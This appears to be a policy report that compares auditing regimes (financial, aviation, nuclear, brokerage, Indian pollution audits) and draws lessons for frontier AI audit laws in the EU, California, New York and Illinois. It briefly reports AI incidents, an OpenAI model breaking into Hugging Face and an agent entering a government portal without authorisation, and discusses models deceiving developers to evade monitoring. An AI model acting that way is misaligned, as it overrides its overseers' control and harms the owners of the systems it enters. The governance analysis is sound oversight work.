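The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 public clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and examine the evidence behind them. Part I.A of the public inspection report lists the most serious findings, which are audits where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

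A finding of this kind does not mean that the accounts were wrong. The audit industry's Center for Audit Quality (2026) counts 312 audits in the 2025 inspections of the six largest firms, with an average deficiency rate of 13% and only one restatement of a company's accounts. The rates for the four biggest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have moved sharply:

| Inspection year | Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
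|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

*Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Thomson Reuters, 2025) gives the figures up to 2024, and *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives the last one. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, did much worse in 2025, at 34% and 33%.

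George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, doubts that the Big Four's audits improved enough in one year to cut their deficiency rate from 20% to 8%. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the odds that chance explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. Something evidently changed, but the calculation can't show whether it was the audits or the inspections.

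Kramer is suspicious of the inspections. The SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, but the latest ones are dated over nine weeks, which might mean that some firms challenged draft findings. Firms can ask the board to change a draft or ask the SEC to review a final report, and the PCAOB updated one inspection report after the SEC ruled on such a request (PCAOB, 2026). The PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and Kramer wants confirmation that neither took part in decisions about the firm. Enforcement has weakened too. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and that fines halved to about $17.6 million.

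Kramer admits that this theory is one speculation based on another. The trend he uses also begins in 2022, when the rate was at its peak. A rate of 8% looks less extraordinary compared with the 12% of 2020, although the speed of the fall still needs explaining. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) interprets the results as a sign of meaningful progress by the firms.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the law keeps draft findings and firms' objections confidential. If a second team re-inspected a random sample of audits under the previous year's criteria, the public could tell whether audits had improved or inspections had become more lenient.

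A 2016 paper by Phillip Lamoreaux gives better evidence than deficiency rates that inspections help. It compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with others in countries that blocked its inspectors. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls.

### Wirecard

Germany had common accounting rules, common auditing standards and a public body to oversee auditors when the payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020. About €1.9 billion that was supposed to be in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist. Wirecard's auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about ten years. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held the money. Confirming a bank balance is one of the most basic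 audit procedures, so this failure had little to do with a missing standard.

The Financial Times had been publishing doubts about Wirecard since 2015. In early 2019 Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning new bets against the company's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. The breakthrough came from a special investigation by KPMG, which Wirecard's supervisory board commissioned under pressure from investors. After about six months, KPMG said it could not verify much of the business Wirecard had reported. Wirecard was also paying KPMG, but KPMG had a narrower task and no past audit opinions to defend.

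In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and certain other companies. Germany also gave its financial regulator stronger investigative powers and made listed companies change audit firms after ten years.

### Engineers who certify their employer's aircraft

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, and the manufacturer's engineers usually know the design best. The agency therefore lets a manufacturer set up a unit of employees who approve work on the FAA's behalf. During development of the 737 MAX, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, while the FAA office that supervised it had a few dozen staff. By late 2016 the agency had handed most of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing.

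Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots tried to counter it. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries reported in October 2019 that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without fully updating the certification documents. Different groups at the FAA had each received only some of the information about MCAS, so nobody there assessed the system as a whole. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of its employees who acted on the FAA's behalf.

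A committee of the US House of Representatives published its own investigation in September 2020. It found that several of these employees knew a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator test and had called the result catastrophic, but none of them told the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in the unit reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, so more government inspectors alone would not have solved the problem.

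Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and a manufacturer that interferes with them can face penalties. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit to reduce opportunities for retaliation, but that some opportunities remained.

Delegation gives the regulator expertise that it could not afford to hire, but the regulator then depends on people whose pay and promotion come from the company, and on the company to report design changes. Evaluators who work inside an AI company but are paid by someone else avoid the conflict of interest over pay, but they still depend on the company for information.

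### Nuclear peers and their insurer

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission urged the American nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of that year, and every company that runs an American nuclear plant belongs to it.

Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other plants, who watch operators at work as well as reading procedures. INPO then rates the plant from 1 to 5. It keeps the rating from the public but shares it with the company's chief executive, and for many years it also shared the results at an annual meeting of the industry's chief executives. The main insurer of American nuclear plants, which the utilities own as a mutual, requires INPO membership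 and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. A poor rating can therefore raise the company's premiums and embarrass its chief executive.

INPO also has the backing of a government regulator. In the 1980s, INPO repeatedly criticised Philadelphia Electric over its Peach Bottom plant, but the company didn't change enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a damning account of its management, and senior executives left.

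The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably helped, but government regulation became stricter and operators gained experience over the same period, so nobody can say how much. The system can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor vessel's lid, which neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed.

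The conditions behind INPO are unusual. Utilities mostly served separate regions, so they had little to lose by showing each other how they worked. They also believed that an accident at one plant could close all of them. Frontier AI developers compete directly for customers and staff, although a bad enough accident might give them a similar shared interest.

### Brokers who must join their regulator

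The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It took its present form in 2007, but the model dates from a 1938 law. A firm that sells securities to the public almost always has to join, so it can't leave if it dislikes the rules.

FINRA drafts a rule and files it with the SEC, which usually invites public comment and decides whether to approve it. FINRA's own examiners then inspect member firms, which have no say over who examines them. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend a broker or expel either from the industry. Firms and brokers can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In November 2024 an appeals court held that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

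FINRA gets much of its money from members' fees, and the industry holds some of the seats on its board. This gives FINRA practical knowledge of the business but creates a risk that it will protect its members. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed to act against dealers who coordinated prices on the Nasdaq market, which the association owned. The association had to separate its regulatory work from the market and give people from outside the industry a majority on its board.

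FINRA has missed frauds as well. An internal review in 2009 found that its staff had failed to properly follow up several years of warnings about Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors billions of dollars. FINRA leaves the auditing of companies' accounts to the companies' own auditors, whose work the PCAOB inspects. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of the brokerage audits the PCAOB inspected in 2025, down from more than 75% a year earlier.

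### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test what happens when audited companies no longer pick and pay their auditors. This had not been tested in any of the systems described above.

In 1996 the state's High Court had ordered highly polluting plants to hire private auditors. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state's pollution board. Many of the usual safeguards were in place. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to be reapproved every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the necessary sampling at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all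 the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the pollution board to test a different system in Ahmedabad and Surat. Of 473 eligible plants, they randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left 240 in the old one. In 2009 and 2010, the plants in the new system had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

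A re-check rate of 20% can be a strong deterrent. If each visit independently has a 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor who falsifies ten visits has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them will be re-checked.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants in the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under each system with the plants' actual pollution.

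| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit when the colleges measured | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and the colleges' | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.09 too low |

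Auditors in the old system reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particulates, while the colleges found 59% over it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still reported far too many readings just under the limit.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The difference therefore came mainly from the incentives, not from selecting more honest auditors.

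About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The pollution board's penalties explain this pattern, since honest audits changed behaviour mainly where the board was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

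The pollution result is less certain than the reporting result. The effect shrinks to 0.11–0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network that ran the study, describes a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but in the paper the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

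The trial also tested the reforms only as a package. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But every auditor in the new system received it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor with a higher fee and no re-checks could keep the money without reporting more accurately, and one who faces re-checks but still needs the plant's business has a reason to stay lenient. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

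### Random assignment outside the trial

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. In 2015 the pollution board began using software to assign auditors at random, and it set their fees in advance. 3ie, which funded the study, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that board officials were still reading through audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to re-measure pollution. Any change to the audit scheme also needed the High Court's approval, which came only in 2015, three years after the board's leaders endorsed the reforms. Two other states considered the model but left their rules unchanged.

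India's government issued national rules on environmental audits in August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* notes that the rules bar auditors with personal, financial or professional links to a project. According to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, the rules also assign auditors at random. However, a government official's report prevails if it conflicts with the auditor's, and nobody has to publish the audit. An honest auditor may therefore have little effect if the official is under pressure.

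Italy provides evidence on a much larger scale. Mayors used to choose the professionals who audited their towns' budgets. A 2011 law replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each town when the current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that had switched with towns that had not yet switched. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%. Towns' budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mostly because they collected more of the property tax that residents already owed.

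The improvements were larger where mayors had probably influenced their previous auditors more, and where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. They also increased with the auditor's expertise. Vannutelli sees a possible trade-off, since a distant auditor may be more impartial but know less about the town. In 2019 the larger towns persuaded the government to let them choose the head of their audit committee again.

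### Which arrangements have evidence behind them?

| Arrangement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Random assignment, fixed pay from a pool and re-checks together | A randomised trial with large effects on honesty, in one industry over two years |
| Random assignment without systematic re-checks | Italy's staggered reform, which measured towns' finances and not the accuracy of audits |
| Bonuses for accuracy | A before-and-after change within the Gujarat trial |
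| Public inspection of auditors | Comparisons of auditors who were and were not open to inspection |
| Peer review tied to insurance | A better safety record, with no comparison group |
| An industry regulator under government supervision | Long use, with no comparison group |
| Qualifications and time limits on working for one client | Mostly custom; Gujarat had both while auditors misreported widely |
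| Certification by the manufacturer's own staff | Custom and shortage of inspectors; investigations found serious weaknesses |

Qualifications are still necessary, because an independent auditor who doesn't understand the work will miss problems too. Bans on consulting and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and clients also make sense, but they are mostly responses to particular scandals. Brundage and colleagues recommend several such safeguards for frontier AI, including waiting periods for moves between developers and auditors, and call for urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and proposes neutral assignment of auditors, as in Gujarat.

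The Gujarat package relied on a second team being able to measure the same chimney with the same equipment and get a comparable number. Frontier AI auditing allows this only for some tasks, such as rescoring saved test answers or confirming which version of a model produced them. Two teams could more easily disagree in good faith about whether a model might deceive its developer, so a bonus for matching the second team could reward conformity instead of accuracy.

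Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and the work at each plant took about three days a year. Only a few organisations can examine a frontier developer in depth, and they need weeks to learn its systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods where learning about a client takes a lot of work. A frontier scheme could start with payment from a common fund and random re-checks of factual findings, which don't require a large pool of firms, although nobody has tested these measures without random assignment.

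## What do laws require developers to record and have audited?

Only lawmakers in Illinois have required frontier developers to hire an independent auditor, and the first audits aren't due until 2028. Other laws in Europe and the United States mainly require developers to document things such as how they manage severe risks, what their tests found and what has gone wrong. None of these laws sets a test score that a model must stay below.

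Four laws place such duties on developers directly. They define the most advanced models by the number of operations (single calculations) in their training.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All providers of general-purpose models; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds as California | Same thresholds as California |
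| What the developer writes | Technical documentation and a training-data summary; risk assessments for the most advanced models | Safety framework, a report with each release, summaries of risk from internal use | Safety framework, a report with each release | As in California, plus an ownership disclosure |
| Who sees it | Mostly the AI Office and companies building on the model | The public; the state's emergency office for internal use and incidents | The public; a new office in the financial regulator | The public; the state's emergency agency and attorney general |
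| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None, but the code calls for outside tests | None | None | Every year |
| Audit criterion | None | None | None | Substantial compliance with the act's main section |
| Applies from | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
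| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Duties in the EU's Act, method in its code

Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model. It must also give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence don't have to keep the technical documentation or give information to those companies, unless the model poses systemic risk.

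The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must also assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents, and test the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Legislators adopted that wording in 2024, but most severe risks still have no agreed standard protocol.

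The voluntary Code of Practice fills part of this gap. In August 2025 the European Commission judged it an adequate way to show compliance. Meta declined to sign it that year, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other adequate way that it meets them. Following the code doesn't give a company a legal presumption that it complies. Under the Act, only following formal European standards does, and the standards now in preparation are mainly for high-risk systems.

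The EU AI Act does not require annual audits. Signatories of the code of practice must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the process, or the company searched for evaluators and couldn't find any. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can demand the access needed.

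These outside testers have no common threshold for acceptable risk, because each signatory proposes its own criteria. The AI Office can reject criteria it finds too weak, so companies may eventually learn from its early decisions the minimum it will accept.

### The template that three states share

Illinois is the third state to adopt the same core rules, after California and New York, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report when it releases the model, with details such as its intended uses and supported languages. If the company also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it must publish and follow a safety framework, and its release reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent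 to which outside evaluators took part.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A model that slowly worsened thousands of people's mental health would not meet this definition.

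A safety framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its protection of unreleased weights, and the risks from models it uses internally. This wording gives the company a lot of freedom. For instance, the company must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it could arguably comply by writing that it rarely uses them.

California has the most experience of this template because its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 1, 2026. In November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice. Its contributors know the subject well, though one author has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the state office that receives developers' reports. *Trust but Verify* argues that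 governments could entrench bad rules by acting too early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. SB 53 is meant to help by producing evidence for later laws.

Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

Coverage depends on computing power, which developers often don't disclose. The Illinois definition also counts the original training run together with any later modification of "a preceding foundation model", so it isn't obvious whether a small company that downloads a very large model and fine-tunes it slightly becomes a frontier developer. Even if it does, the revenue test would exempt it from the heavier duties.

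A company could describe its approach to a subject in one sentence or twenty pages. Longer frameworks would give outsiders more to check, but officials who demanded a lot of detail might push companies towards methods that soon become outdated.

The states' definition of a critical safety incident may be the most urgent problem, because it leaves out many events that regulators would probably want to know about. Under the Illinois act, loss of control over a model qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model would probably not qualify on that ground. It might qualify under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, but only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to make sure the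 government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### What the Illinois auditor must check

The Illinois Senate voted 52 to 5 for SB 315 and the House voted 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 7, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law's audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York.

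From January 1, 2028, a company above both thresholds must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that crosses them later has 90 days to hire one. The auditor must be competent and have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make the fee depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as industrial plants did in Gujarat, where auditors underreported the plants' pollution.

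The developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the model itself, so an auditor would have to argue that these are among the "materials" it needs.

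In the report, the auditor must:

- decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's main section
- explain any material deviations and recommend improvements
- assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority
- describe the method, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest
- name the people involved, and have the lead auditor sign.

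The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The state also receives a redacted copy. Officials who ask for more are entitled under the act only to a version with permitted redactions, so they may have to judge the developer's compliance without seeing the most sensitive findings.

The required audit covers only Section 10 of the act, which contains the rules on frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries and false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15 and whistleblower protections are in Section 20, so the auditor doesn't have to check either. This may be a drafting mistake, because in Section 17 legislators allowed a federal law to replace the Illinois rules only if it required audits of incident reporting, and they described such audits as equivalent to their own.

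Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) accurately describes the act as a shift from transparency to verification, but the auditor verifies only whether the developer kept its promises, not whether the promises were good enough. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which exist for company accounts but not for frontier safety. The act also doesn't define substantial compliance.

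Suppose a developer promises in its framework to investigate every serious monitoring alert within 24 hours and, according to its logs, meets the deadline for 96% of them. Auditors could disagree about whether this is substantial compliance or a material deviation. A competitor that promised only to investigate alerts "promptly" would be much harder to fault, even if it took three days.

Developers therefore have a reason to make vaguer promises, especially since breaking a promise can also lead to a fine. The act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer might easily afford the fine but still want to avoid the publicity of a lawsuit by the attorney general.

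A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so readers can see when it removes a specific promise and can object. But the auditor can't fail the developer merely for choosing a weaker rule.

### Auditors whom nobody has to hire

California has instead chosen to regulate auditors before requiring audits. Governor Gavin Newsom approved two laws on September 9, 2026. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to publish, by January 1, 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk.

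An applicant to become an auditor must show that it has qualified staff and explain which tests and measures it would use. An auditor may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must consider whether applicants are free from the control of the companies they assess, and it must set up procedures for suspending or removing an auditor over conflicts of interest, poor records or weak security. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

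SB 813 doesn't require any company to use one of these organisations. It explicitly doesn't make an audit a condition of developing or selling a model, and failing to meet a standard identified under it doesn't by itself make a company liable. A developer might still want an audit that follows one of these standards, because it would be relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sued over harm from the model.

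An earlier version of the bill came closer to defining what a model must do to pass an audit. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of that version described audits of a model against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law has no such standard and does not define what a safe model would look like. It defines a covered audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The agency will decide who is fit to audit.

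The companion law creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit must be registered, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove an auditor. State-licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules.

Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a client while they take part in its audit. An earlier version would have banned such jobs for 12 months after the audit, which would have been a stronger safeguard. An auditor can now apply to a client the day after the audit ends, although the law's general rules on independence may still prohibit reaching an understanding about a job before then.

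Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the subject and recommend a law for licensing outside auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The bill itself does not license auditors or require audits, but legislators may consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

These dates don't fit together well. Developers covered by the Illinois law will need auditors from January 2028. California's designation criteria are due that same month, and its registration rule begins a year later. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". She was speaking about further legislation, since no law enacted so far requires frontier developers to have an annual audit in 2027.

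### One developer under several laws

Larkfield is a hypothetical Californian developer with $2 billion in annual revenue and customers in all three states and Europe. It has signed the EU code. In March 2028 it releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning.

The model passes the European threshold about a ninth of the way through pre-training, and Larkfield must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will. Pre-training alone leaves the model below the American threshold, but the states also count later training, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶ and puts it over. European guidance also counts the computing power a developer uses to generate training data, which the Illinois definition doesn't mention, so Larkfield should keep separate tallies.

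It can reuse much of its paperwork:

| Document | Where Larkfield can use it | What it must add |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All three states, and as a basis for its EU framework | For the EU, harmful manipulation and measurable tiers of risk |
| System card | As the release report in all three states, and as a basis for the EU Model Report | Machine-readable summaries for Illinois; more detail for the AI Office |
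| Internal-use summary | California and Illinois | A separate filing in each state |
| Training-data summary | EU | The Commission's own template |
| Model Documentation Form | EU | Nothing for the states |
| Ownership disclosure | Illinois | A new filing every year |
| Audit report | Illinois | A redacted version for the public |

The system card saves Larkfield the most work, because Illinois explicitly accepts a system card or model card that contains the required information in place of a separate report. The training-data summary may also help Larkfield in California. According to the digest of the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an older law there requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data.

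Larkfield can't reuse its outside checks as easily. Under the EU code, independent evaluators test what the model can do, while the Illinois auditor examines whether the company followed the act. The evaluators' report would be useful evidence for the auditor, but it can't replace the audit, because Illinois accepts substitutes only under federal law. The audit report wouldn't satisfy the code either, because an auditor can complete it without testing the model.

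Differences in definitions cause more trouble than differences in format. The EU code covers harmful manipulation, the use of a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, but Larkfield's framework for the states could leave it out because their definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include it. If Larkfield publishes a single framework for both the states and the EU, it takes on an additional duty in Illinois, which can fine it for failing to follow anything in its own framework. Its lawyers might therefore advise keeping two documents, which would make its practices harder for outsiders to understand.

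Suppose a thief copies the model's weights but nobody has yet used them to hurt anyone. As a signatory of the EU code, Larkfield would have five days to report a serious security breach. Under both the Illinois and California laws, the theft is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone does die, Larkfield has 72 hours to inform Illinois and 15 days to inform California. Sending everyone the same report by the earliest deadline would be simplest, but the state laws don't require Larkfield to report the theft while there is still time to prevent harm.

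Larkfield must also publish a new report when it "substantially" modifies a model, and its framework must explain how it decides whether a change counts as substantial. A competitor could set a higher threshold and publish half as many reports for the same number of changes.

The laws also differ on how long developers must keep records. Illinois requires them to keep the full audit report for as long as they offer the model plus five years, while the EU code requires them to keep documentation for ten years after the model's release. If Larkfield withdraws its 2028 model in March 2030, it can discard the audit report in 2035 but must keep the European records until 2038. Keeping everything until the latest date would cost little, and auditors would not have to work out which records should still exist.

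### Proposals in Australia and Washington

Australia may be next to require outside checks. On November 10, 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced six duties for frontier developers after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare statistics. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that companies would have to submit models to independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks and quickly notify the government of significant incidents. A new regulator could impose penalties. The government expects to legislate in early 2027 but hasn't published a bill, so it isn't yet clear which companies the rules would cover or what an evaluator would have to find.

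The US Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI law either. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the three main bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get officials' approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. All three would leave stricter state laws in place, so Larkfield would have to meet federal requirements as well as its existing ones.

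The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, an earlier discussion draft (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), goes furthest in specifying what an audit should establish. It proposes that large developers hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year. The auditor would check compliance, as in Illinois, and also assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate.

The draft is stronger than the Illinois law in several other ways. Auditors would have access to staff and systems as well as documents, and would have to disclose any material limits on their access. If new information invalidated an earlier finding, the auditor would have seven days to tell the government, which would help keep audits up to date. An auditor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. Each day of a violation would count separately, so a developer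 that went 60 days without a licensed auditor could owe up to $60 million.

Safeguards would be adequate if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its expected catastrophic harm. This criterion defines what passes, but it would be very hard to apply. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year, and the worst plausible attack with its help would cost $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of that attack is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails.

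No existing test can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, and a developer would have a strong incentive to estimate the benefits generously. Many people might also object to a rule that let a company accept a 1% yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, particularly if most of the benefits would go to its customers and most of the harm to strangers.

Lawmakers elsewhere may have avoided setting a pass mark for similar reasons. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would let each auditor propose its own tests and measures, subject to government approval, so two licensed auditors could still reach different verdicts on the same model. The Commerce Department could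 reduce these differences by writing thresholds and methods into regulations, but its power to do so would expire after three years.

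## How deep should an audit of a frontier developer go?

An audit could mean anything from three weeks of querying a model to several years of work inside the company that built it. No frontier AI law enacted so far specifies how much evidence an auditor must see before signing an opinion. Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal, a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, much as "limited" and "reasonable" assurance do in financial auditing.

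| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to models | Black-box, to several versions | Gray-box, plus samples of training and test logs | White-box, to every model | Also tamper-evident logs and hardware checks |
| Access to the company | Written statements and a few key staff | Decision records, past incidents, staff across several teams | Any system, process or relevant person | Full access for several independent teams, with short-notice inspections |
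| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring policy gaps | Negligence; selective reporting of tests | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
| Can't rule out | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any concealment | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Entirely new ways to cheat |
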